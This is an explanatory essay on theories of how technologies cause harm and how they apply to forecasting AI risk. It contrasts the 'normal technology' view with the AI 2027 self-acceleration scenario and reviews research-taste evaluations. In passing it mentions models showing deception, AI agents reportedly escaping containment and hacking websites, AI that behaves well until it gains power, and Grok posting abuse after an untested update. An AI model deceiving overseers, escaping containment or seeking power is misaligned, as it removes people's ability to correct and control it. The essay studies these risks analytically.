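# Theories of how technologies cause societal harm and their role in forecasting AI risk

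## How a new technology comes to cause harm

A theory of technological harm explains how an invention leads to damage. It covers who adopts the technology, what they do with it, what protects the people around them and how governments react. Scholars have argued about the social effects of machines since at least Karl Marx, and anyone who forecasts harm from artificial intelligence (AI) relies on such a theory, whether or not they state it.

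That reliance explains why people who agree about what AI can do still forecast very different amounts of harm. The clearest measurement of this kind of disagreement concerns the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, forecasters with a record of accuracy and members of the public. The economists and AI specialists hardly differed on capability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, published under the same title, economists gave an average probability of 61 per cent, and AI experts 62 per cent, that by 2030 AI will at least be able to finish programming tasks that would take a person five days and run semi-autonomous laboratories. Experts still disagreed about growth and employment. Karger and colleagues found that most of this disagreement came from beliefs about what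 highly capable AI does to an economy, and less from beliefs about the pace of progress. Some economists said they expected strong AI but fairly ordinary growth because, with electricity, cars and personal computers, decades passed between wide adoption and gains in productivity. Growth is not harm, but these economists were reasoning from a theory of how technologies spread.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast had said about AI into separate premises, and then compared optimists with pessimists in pairs. In the argument over existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final), statements of present fact made up about 39 per cent of the premises but only 19 per cent of the basic disagreements. Claims about causes and about the future made up two-thirds of the disagreements.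 For instance, Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award in computing, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as he thinks they always have. Yampolskiy is not reassured by that record, because nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe. One podcast is a narrow sample, and the arguments people make in public may not be why they hold their views. Still, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, describe the same pattern within single organisations, where people with similar training look at the same data and reach very different conclusions about risk.

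Some of the apparent disagreement between forecasters arises because they are predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. But forecasters also have a real disagreement about the steps between a capability and its effects.

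### From development to impact

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a causal chain with five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. It illustrates the chain with spear phishing, in which a criminal tries to get into an organisation's computer systems by sending deceptive messages tailored to particular people.

A company develops a new general-purpose model. The model then becomes available to various users, including a cybercriminal who uses it to automatically write and send spear phishing messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs only if a message works and the criminal gains access to sensitive information. Further damage, called the impact, depends on how that information is used. The criminal might sell it to a foreign state, which could copy a weapon or learn to exploit its weaknesses,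 and people may die as a result.

Defences can prevent or reduce harm at any step. Staff who recognise a suspicious message keep the criminal out, and a company that plants false documents on its servers makes even a successful theft less valuable. The number of steps also partly explains why people who agree about a technology's development can forecast very different amounts of damage. Suppose two people agree about development but differ by a factor of two at each of the four steps that follow, always in the same direction. If the steps multiply, their estimates of the final damage differ by a factor of sixteen, even though neither holds an unusual view about any one step.

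Bernardi and colleagues define an initial harm as, roughly, an event that would by default leave someone worse off or violate someone's rights. "By default" allows for harms that are later repaired. For example, a worker who loses a job to AI has suffered an initial harm, but ends up no poorer if compensation exceeds the lost wages. Analysts draw the boundaries between steps partly for convenience. An analyst who cares about break-ins to computer systems can start from the break-in, then work backwards to several possible causes, such as phishing or a disloyal employee, and forwards to several possible consequences.

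Phishing is a case of misuse, because the user intends harm. In an accident, the user does not intend harm, but the use still carries a worrying likelihood of it. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of institutions that hand more and more decisions to AI because it appears to decide better or more cheaply than people do. Each handover may look sensible, but the initial harm is that AI systems make high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. The impact ranges from some very bad decisions to a permanent loss of control over society. There may be no user in the ordinary sense, so Bernardi and colleagues suggest "operation" as a more general word for the third step.

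The distinction between misuse and accidents matters to forecasters because the two increase for different reasons. Misuse requires someone with a motive, whom the threat of punishment may deter. Accidents require only ordinary users, so one would expect more of them as use increases, and punishment is less effective at preventing harm that nobody intended. The chain is also easier to apply to misuse, because an observer can identify the first time a criminal's plan succeeds. Bernardi and colleagues concede that the point at which a gradual handover of decisions becomes an "initial harm" is more a matter of definition. They add that AI often contributes to harm indirectly and diffusely, far more so than cigarettes do. Such harm is hard to count and even harder to forecast.

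### Spread and response: the case of the car

Bernardi and colleagues' second step, diffusion, covers two processes that are better kept apart. Deployment means making a technology available to users. Diffusion means its spread through a society, measured by who uses it, how much and for what. A carmaker deploys a new model on the day it goes on sale. Diffusion depends on how many households buy cars, how far they drive them, and whether they use them for commuting or for weekend trips. The danger to pedestrians depends on the amount of traffic, so cars that are on sale but not yet on the road don't add to it.

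Adaptation means changes in society that reduce the harm a technology causes at a given level of use. A fall in pedestrian deaths counts as adaptation if the roads are as busy as before, but not if it happens because people drive less. In Britain, the number of pedestrian collisions rose and later fell, and Bernardi and colleagues attribute the decline in deaths to speed limits and road safety campaigns as well as to greater caution among pedestrians. Some adaptations require a new invention, such as the airbag. Climate policy makes a similar distinction. Cutting emissions tackles the source of the harm, like restrictions on which AI systems companies build and release, while adapting to a warmer climate reduces the damage from the warming that still happens.

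Resilience is a society's capacity to adapt to new harms and recover from them. Bernardi and colleagues describe it as the ability to repeat a cycle of identifying a risk, finding and assessing possible responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they work. For cars, this means having people who count collisions, engineers who can test remedies, and a government that can impose a speed limit and find out whether it helped. A country with all of these is well placed to deal with an unfamiliar vehicle, even if it has no rule for that vehicle yet.

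Response lag is the time between the first harm, or the first credible warning, and an effective response. For the car, it runs from the early collisions to the measures that reduced deaths. The lag can continue long after people understand the harm. Smoking is the standard example, since decades passed between a wide understanding of its consequences and the measures that reduced it. How much damage a lag does depends on diffusion. A ten-year delay may do little harm if few people own the technology, but a great deal if it is in daily use everywhere. A forecast of harm therefore needs to estimate both how fast the technology will spread and how fast the response will come, because either estimate alone is of very little use.

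### Whether technology or society decides

Technological determinism is the view that a technology's own properties determine its effects on society. Its motto comes from Marx, who wrote that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. According to Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, that remark started the modern debate, and a classic article by the economist Robert Heilbroner revived it.

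In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) split Marx's sentence into two claims. One is that technologies arrive in a fixed order. Heilbroner thought this was broadly true because inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, most advances are small, and scientists can predict the general direction of progress even when they cannot date it. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500, for example. Knowledge and manufacturing skill both limit what an age can build. Hero of Alexandria had a kind of steam engine in antiquity, but it was an expensive toy. A steam engine that did useful work required people who could cast large iron cylinders accurately, and other industries that could supply and use it.

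The other claim, that a given technology brings a given kind of society with it, bears more directly on harm, and Heilbroner was more careful about it. He accepted that the steam-mill required semi-skilled or unskilled workers who gathered at one site, worked to the machine's schedule and answered to managers, whereas the hand-mill had suited craftsmen working at home. But the Soviet Union, which called itself socialist, had much the same factories as the capitalist countries. Japan had women office workers but hardly any typewriters, which counts against the engineers' claim that the typewriter brought women into offices. Societies also influence invention. Manufacture with interchangeable parts failed to take hold in France and England for lack of government interest or market demand, but flourished in America, where it had government support and labour was expensive. Heilbroner settled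 for what the philosopher William James had called "soft determinism". He thought one could predict from future technology that there would be technicians and bureaucrats, but not whether they would work under capitalism or socialism.

The main rival is the social shaping of technology, the view that social choices form both a technology and its effects. Its classic case is the bicycle. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, asked what the machine meant to each group of people concerned with it. Young men "of means and nerve" rode the high-wheeled penny-farthing for sport. Convention kept women off it but allowed them tricycles. Anti-cyclists threw stones and pushed sticks into the wheels. These groups wanted incompatible things, such as speed and safety, and some of the eventual solutions were legal or moral, such as a change of attitude towards women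 in trousers. On this account, the low-wheeled "safety bicycle" resulted from nineteen years of working out these conflicts, from 1879 to 1898, whereas a conventional history would date its invention to 1884.

In the lecture notes *The Social Construction of Technology*, Keel (2016) draws on Bijker's work to describe a similar dispute over the air tyre. Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration, but sporting cyclists did not mind vibration, and many people thought the tyre ugly and liable to slip sideways. It won acceptance once it turned out to solve a different problem, by making bicycles faster.

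Pinch and Bijker conclude from such cases that something is a problem only when it is a problem for some group, a principle that applies fairly well to harm. If the people a technology hurts are scattered or ignored, those who could act may barely have registered a problem, so for them the response lag has hardly begun. The bicycle case is limited evidence, though. Cyclists were free to decide that speed mattered more than comfort, but how fast a tyre was did not depend on their agreement. The groups also had nineteen years to argue, and the machine threatened mostly its riders.

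A strict determinist could forecast harm from a list of capabilities. Someone who holds the social view would also have to forecast what firms, users, courts and legislatures will do, which is harder and allows for a wider range of outcomes, good and bad. Neither position is convincing in its pure form. Heilbroner's last thought on the subject is the most useful for forecasting: he regarded determinism as the problem of a particular historical period, when technical change has been unleashed but the agencies for guiding it are still rudimentary. On that reading, how far a technology determines its own effects depends on how much public control exists at the time.

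### Where the main views part

Current theories of AI harm differ mainly over the later steps from technology to harm: how fast AI will spread, how strong society's defences against harmful uses will be, and how well the public and governments will respond.

One view is that people and institutions will slow AI's effects, as they did with earlier technologies used across the whole economy, and that this will leave time to adapt. A second view is that very capable AI would overcome the usual delays because it could solve the problems that slow its own adoption. Sarma and colleagues treat the choice between these two views as one of the field's cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's forecast. A third view is that destructive uses can arrive before the defences against them, even if AI spreads slowly through most of the economy. A fourth is that harm comes from the organisations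 that build and run AI, and from the unequal power of those who make decisions about it and those who live with the results.

The answers to the three questions depend on one another. Someone who expects diffusion to take decades can tolerate a slow and clumsy government, because it will have time for several attempts, but someone who expects diffusion to take two or three years will think defences must already be in place.

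## The view that people and institutions will slow AI's effects

The best-known version of this view comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology that most of the economy will use, like electricity or the internet. They expect its large economic and social effects to take decades.

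Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, and the world they describe has far more advanced AI than existed in 2025. They decline to forecast beyond that world, saying that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but could not have predicted computers. They call their forecast a median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They also offer it as a recommendation, arguing that people can and should keep AI as a tool under their control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

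### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide development into methods and products, and diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give an example of each stage. Large language models are a method, and an AI code editor is a product. Early adoption is individuals creating simple apps with AI. Adaptation is "extreme personalization", which presumably means that people expect software made just for them. Narayanan and Kapoor use "adaptation" for any reorganisation of firms, laws and habits around a technology, whether or not it reduces harm, so "reorganisation" is a clearer name.

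Methods improve more slowly than the volume of research suggests, because researchers concentrate on popular ideas. For example, the field neglected neural networks for decades. Computing costs and growing secrecy among companies may slow progress further. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods could improve arbitrarily fast.

Turning a method into a product takes longer because the product has to be reliable. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving lets a company collect more realistic data, which improves the driving. That loop took over two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people, so companies could expand testing only a little each round. Even where safety matters less, much of what an organisation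 knows is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry or even each firm. Some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials, and societies will not allow an unlimited number of these.

Early adoption depends on users. A company can release a product to everyone overnight, but people still need time to change how they work and to learn what the product does badly. Reorganisation is the least predictable stage, because it often requires many people to act together. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), written five months after the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier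 waves of software have already sped up the easy parts of most work. The parts that AI now speeds up are therefore seldom the slowest steps, which limit the whole process.

### Why a better design would not remove the limits

The guide also restates the thesis as a short argument. A long causal chain separates an increase in AI capability from its effects on society. Benefits and risks arise when people deploy or use AI, not when a company develops it, so individuals, firms and governments have many opportunities to influence what happens. Many of the limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, and it cannot remove them by improving its own design. An AI that had redesigned itself many times would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial. The speed of development therefore matters less than people tend to think, and most of the effort to gain benefits and reduce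 risks should go into deployment and use.

The same reasoning leads Narayanan and Kapoor to favor an unusual form of control, limiting how much power capable AI systems get. They distinguish a system's power, meaning its ability to change its environment, from its capability. People who fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, generally doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power. They therefore concentrate on the next step, alignment, which means making the system's goals match human intentions.

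Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits "are (and should be)" external, and much of their argument depends on the words in brackets. Some limits are physical, such as the time a patient takes to respond to a drug. Others are choices, such as a rule that a doctor must approve a prescription, and these last only as long as people keep them. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that market forces will mostly preserve human control, because badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. *ai is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, replies that companies in a race may accept errors in exchange for speed. The thesis is therefore partly a forecast that institutions will keep the limits they have chosen when doing so is expensive.

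### The evidence from high-stakes decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are serious. Their main evidence is a list of about 50 applications of predictive optimization, their term for using machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour or what will happen to them. An agency might predict, for example, whether a defendant will commit another crime or a parent will mistreat a child. Such applications have become common, but most use statistical techniques that are decades old, typically a regression on a few hand-picked factors. Narayanan and Kapoor found that few used more complex machine learning and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. They conclude that diffusion in these fields lags decades behind invention, largely because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will fail.

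Epic, a health software company, made a tool that illustrates the danger. The tool predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. In testing, it was therefore partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made, and that information was missing for patients whose sepsis nobody had noticed yet.

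This is good evidence that hospitals ought to adopt AI slowly. It is weaker evidence that they do, because the tool spread before outsiders checked it. The researchers who measured its failures in 2021 described it as "widely implemented". Slow adoption in the listed applications may also have a second explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor think that much of human affairs is close to unpredictable. If so, a newer model may have been only slightly more accurate than the simple regression a courthouse kept. We could then learn less from the lag about how quickly people adopt AI for tasks at which a newer model is far better than an older one. In some fields, the law restrains adoption more firmly, as with the American regulator's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's rules for high-risk AI.

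### What the view forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor expect accidents with AI to follow the pattern of other industries. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers competed by neglecting safety while other people were harmed, until regulation made the companies pay for the harm. The outcome was better for self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious of the main companies, had the best safety record and took the lead, while Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Social media turned out worse because researchers still dispute which harms the platforms cause, and regulators acted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media. Forecasters can therefore expect accidents to be worst where victims cannot easily trace the harm to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis,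 which is a serious gap in a theory of AI risk.

They return to phishing to discuss misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a criminal, so training models to refuse harmful requests will never be a sufficient defence. The main protection has to come later, from email filters, secure browsers and trained staff. For biological weapons, it would come from controls on dangerous materials and equipment. They also expect defenders to benefit from AI, for example by using it to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

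Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. An asteroid strike is uncertain in this way. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10 per cent estimate of nuclear war within a decade is different, because the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet. *ai is not normal technology* argues persuasively that AI catastrophe is more like nuclear war, since it depends on billions of future decisions about how to deploy AI, and on adversaries. If that is right, more research will narrow the uncertainty but cannot remove it.

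Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic about controlling AI because organisations test a system on low-stakes tasks before trusting it with important ones. A company will not put a robot in charge of a factory if it breaks traffic laws when told to fetch paperclips quickly. Such testing is much better at catching a system that makes mistakes than one that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help developers detect it. They also propose using methods from other kinds of engineering, such as giving a system only the access it needs, making its actions reversible, and installing automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading in a falling stock market.

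If AI is normal in their sense, the most important harms will be less dramatic than any of these: job losses in particular occupations, inequality, mass surveillance, a weaker press and the erosion of democracy. Such harms come from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests.

This ranking of risks explains why Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience over restricting who can build powerful AI. A government that fears an uncontrollable superintelligence will want a few closely supervised developers, but they argue that such concentration worsens the ordinary risks and creates single points of failure, as when computer worms spread through the near-universal Windows software of the 2000s. They also don't think estimating probabilities can settle the matter, because estimates of AI catastrophe rest on personal judgement and differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore begin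 with measures that would help whether or not superintelligence proves uncontrollable, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. They also cautiously support openly released models, while admitting that these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

### "Normal" is neither mild nor predictable

Many readers have misunderstood the word "normal". The Industrial Revolution was normal in this sense, and it brought overcrowded cities, brutal working conditions and new political movements. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson lists what has been normal in the history of technology, including financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and a dangerous early period before regulation catches up.

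A "normal" technology can still have effects that people don't foresee. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most observers were surprised by AI companions and by "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop in long conversations with chatbots. They add that AI manipulation of elections was widely predicted but had not happened. They conclude that institutions need to react quickly to harms that nobody predicted. The title "AI as Technology" would have been more accurate, they say, but would not have conveyed that they oppose treating AI as an exception.

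In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the writer Audrey Watters (2026) shares Narayanan and Kapoor's impatience with predictions of doom but argues that the word "normal" implies steady, inevitable progress and hides the corporate and military interests that decide what engineers build. The objection about inevitability is a little unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism outright and say that AI's benefits will not arrive automatically. But a theory that explains delay by habits and institutions can easily leave out who profits from the result.

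### Is the thesis a tautology?

Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that the causal chain is the core of their thesis. Anyone who accepts the chain accepts the thesis, they say, so many readers find the thesis "almost tautological". They call it a very weak claim, worth stating only because believers in superintelligence reject it.

In this weak form, the thesis is compatible with almost any future. If AI transformed the economy in three years, it would still have gone through the four stages, only very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that the later stages take decades and that people can keep control without solving alignment. These stronger claims are the ones that could be wrong and that matter for forecasting.

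One of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about control has a similar weakness. They argue that it is not useful to call AI more intelligent than people who can use AI themselves. *ai is not normal technology* objects that this is true by definition, because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the human team. In chess, humans stopped adding anything to teams of humans and computers around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as a special case because speed is decisive. The objection is that predicting protein structures does not depend on speed in the same way, and AI far outperforms people there too.

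Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so a more capable model would not refute their thesis. They suggest watching adoption instead. In 2025 they knew of no case in which people had rapidly adopted AI for consequential tasks, even where regulation did not prevent it. Several such cases would be strong evidence against the thesis. So would a better model that ended a long delay across a whole industry without any change in law or organisation.

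Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that risks arise at deployment would also be weaker if systems caused serious harm before release, which is no longer far-fetched. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that others in his field once said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems. Aaronson thinks both have now happened, and he is impatient with sceptics who respond by naming a new threshold. His complaint is about sceptics in general, and Narayanan and Kapoor never promised that AI would fail at mathematics. Escapes are a bigger problem for their premise, because an agent that gets out during testing can affect outsiders before the developer has any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a laboratory's security is another external limit, but then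 the development stage needs its own defences.

### The admission about recursive self-improvement

In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved, meaning that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, in a repeating loop. The admission seems puzzling at first, because if the important limits on AI's effects lie outside the laboratory, faster research inside it should hardly matter.

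The AI company Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own work it had automated, and some readers took it as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan (2026) disagreed in a Substack note, pointing out that many software teams already had AI write nearly all their code but still needed engineers and released products only moderately faster. Narayanan expects people to keep the work that falls between well-defined tasks, and regards this human bottleneck as essential to staying in control. Narayanan suggests that regulators should target "full" self-improvement, the closed loop in which control could break down.

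The admission therefore matters mainly for safety. Drug trials and old laws would still delay economic effects, but human control depends on people having regular chances to inspect AI development and intervene in it. Companies that compete on speed have a reason to reduce those chances. There are signs that the loop has partly begun. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an assessment that Anthropic commissioned from the evaluation organisation METR. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they would previously have improved in two, and attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public. Even if the estimate is accurate, it concerns the methods stage,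 and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not require progress at that stage to be slow.

### The view at the end of 2026

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor, together with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani, founded a non-profit institute called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, state its outlook as four theses:

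- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could benefit society broadly.
- The speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities will.
- Institutions provide stability but need serious reform.
- Alignment is only one of many defences against AI's risks, and resilience, now the most neglected, should become central.

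STABL also sorts views of AI on a two-by-two chart. One axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many heads of AI companies rate the potential high and ignore the bottlenecks, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics. Other people understand the bottlenecks well but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. STABL places itself among those who take both seriously. In medicine, for example, an enthusiast may predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic may reply that clinical trials take years. For STABL, the next question would be whether regulators could make trials faster, perhaps by allowing some of the testing to be done in computer simulations.

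The chart is slightly biased in favour of the people who drew it. Someone who studies the bottlenecks closely can still conclude that very capable AI would overcome them, and would also belong in STABL's quadrant. The programme also complicates the original thesis. In 2025, slow institutions were part of the reason to expect time for adaptation. Reforms that speed up the benefits could shorten that time, unless the reformers can distinguish delays that protect people from those that only waste time.

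Critics in 2026 argued that events had already contradicted the view. *ai is not normal technology* cites the rapid automation of programming, and contends that Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion were failing as well. It grants that they may be completely right about slow diffusion, but argues that a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) develops this point, arguing that if AI eventually does everything better than people, it will also do whatever new jobs it creates, and that anyone who doubts this now has to name something AI cannot learn. The argument assumes that whoever does a job better ends up doing it. Air traffic control shows that this can take a long time, though a delay does not mean it will never happen.

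The economic evidence fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. Thompson observed in May 2026 that American unemployment was still below 5 per cent and that employment of radiologists, whose work had seemed easy to automate, was still rising. Both facts are consistent with slow diffusion, but also with the early years of a much faster change.

The most informative dispute is now about which tasks AI can learn to do. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly, which is necessary because such a result can go out of date within months. Later in November, Anthropic's AI, Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous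 open problem in mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, as saying that the methods should extend to anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Kapoor and colleagues can accept the proof as another success on a checkable task, but they disagree with Yudkowsky about how much of AI research is checkable. An engineer can quickly measure whether a change makes a model cheaper to train, but may need years to find out whether a new line of research was worth pursuing.

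## The view that very capable AI would overcome the usual delays

On the opposing view, AI will speed up its own development until it can remove the obstacles that slowed electricity and the car. The best-known version is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), a month-by-month scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's material as a story.

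The year in the title was the group's single most likely date for artificial general intelligence. Their median estimates were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035 according to Kokotajlo and Lifland. Alexander suggested in *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that the story be read as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four in five of the futures they thought plausible. The group has since judged that events are moving somewhat more slowly than in the story. But the mechanism matters more than the date, because the loop could also start later, such as in 2032.

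### How AI research could accelerate itself

The scenario follows OpenBrain, an imaginary American company that builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means the company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run, but it covers only better algorithms, which produce about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power.

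In early 2026 a model called Agent-1 raises OpenBrain's multiplier to 1.5, and later versions raise it to 2. Agent-2 raises it to 3 in January 2027. Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and implementing experiments, but three quarters of OpenBrain's scientists still have better "research taste", the judgement of what to study and which experiments to run. Agent-3 follows in March and writes code better than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, but the multiplier rises only to 4.

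The multiplier stays that low because coding is only part of research. Suppose coding used to take three quarters of a project's time. Even instant coding would make the project only four times as fast. Further acceleration has to come from better research taste, so OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to build exercises to train it. By the end of 2027, OpenBrain's AI surpasses all humans at all tasks, although Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this stretch could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

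They also expect the loop to run into diminishing returns. If human researchers would have reached the limits of an approach after five to ten years, AI with a multiplier of 100 would reach the same limits in 18 to 37 days. The multiplier would not by itself allow progress beyond those limits. The final system's capability therefore depends on how far away the limits are, which nobody knows.

### Why slow adopters might not matter

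Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this and still expect slow effects, since they think the important delays come after development. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project that Alexander helped to write, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong adopters. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, connect the software to its own systems and train its doctors, and even the boldest hospitals are probably careful. A doctor can use a language model without any of this, by typing in a treatment plan and asking what is missing. The reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement.

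According to this argument, the most aggressive adopters set the pace. The reply's example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In July 2025, an untested update led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and post violent abuse for hours. The company briefly withdrew Grok, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

The example shows that one reckless company can expose millions of people to a faulty product, however careful everyone else is. It is weaker evidence about decisions with serious consequences. A doctor who consults a chatbot, for example, still signs the prescription, and that safeguard works as long as the doctor reads the answer critically. The number of users is also a poor measure of how much they rely on AI. The AI Futures Project answers that influence does not depend on hours of use, since an official could take a country's tariff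 rates from a chatbot in a single session. Some journalists suspected that American officials had done this in April 2025, but the government denied it.

The reply then focuses on three adopters: AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and employ the people who are best at using AI, so they have no obvious reason to wait. Politicians and their staff could use AI while deciding how to regulate it. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. If adoption by these three groups is enough to start the process, slow adoption elsewhere, such as in a courthouse that keeps its old regression model, would not protect anyone. The AI Futures Project accepts that factories are harder to automate, especially where this requires robots.

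The AI Futures Project also disputes the lesson that Narayanan and Kapoor draw from self-driving cars. It argues that because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, the two decades that the cars needed may reflect an inefficient way of learning from data, which future AI could improve on. One reader, who had taught people to ride motorcycles, objected that learners seem to draw on skills that evolution has already given them. The argument also applies less widely than the AI Futures Project suggests, because even a learner that needs fewer observations may have to wait just as long for each one, as in a drug trial.

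### TasteVal: choosing experiments

The scenario's mechanism depends on research taste, and in 2025 estimates of it were largely guesswork. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of it using eight AI research tasks, one of which might resemble choosing the best training text from a large, messy collection. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code, to separate judgement from coding ability. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

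The score is a ratio of computing time. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a result that the AI reached in 20, the AI scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, and an attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as a human one. Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months since. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing time, doubled about every 15 months throughout. Newer models therefore reach good solutions much sooner, but their best solutions are improving at the old pace. The faster trend matters more if research is held back by a shortage of computing power rather than of good ideas.

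Jaffe and Sherburn also found that none of 540 submissions by AI models had a component that was new to the literature. The human experts invented nothing either, which weakens this result as evidence against the models' originality. Most people and most successful models combined known methods. The models were worse than the best humans at the basic skill of checking whether a small improvement was noise.

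TasteVal measures how efficiently an AI works towards a goal that someone else has set and can score quickly, but not whether the AI would choose a worthwhile goal itself. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

### CRUX: completing a whole project

CRUX, a project that tests AI agents on long, open-ended work, examined the abilities that TasteVal leaves out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when the data a model receives have changed. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional computing power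 to write its own paper on each question. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers.

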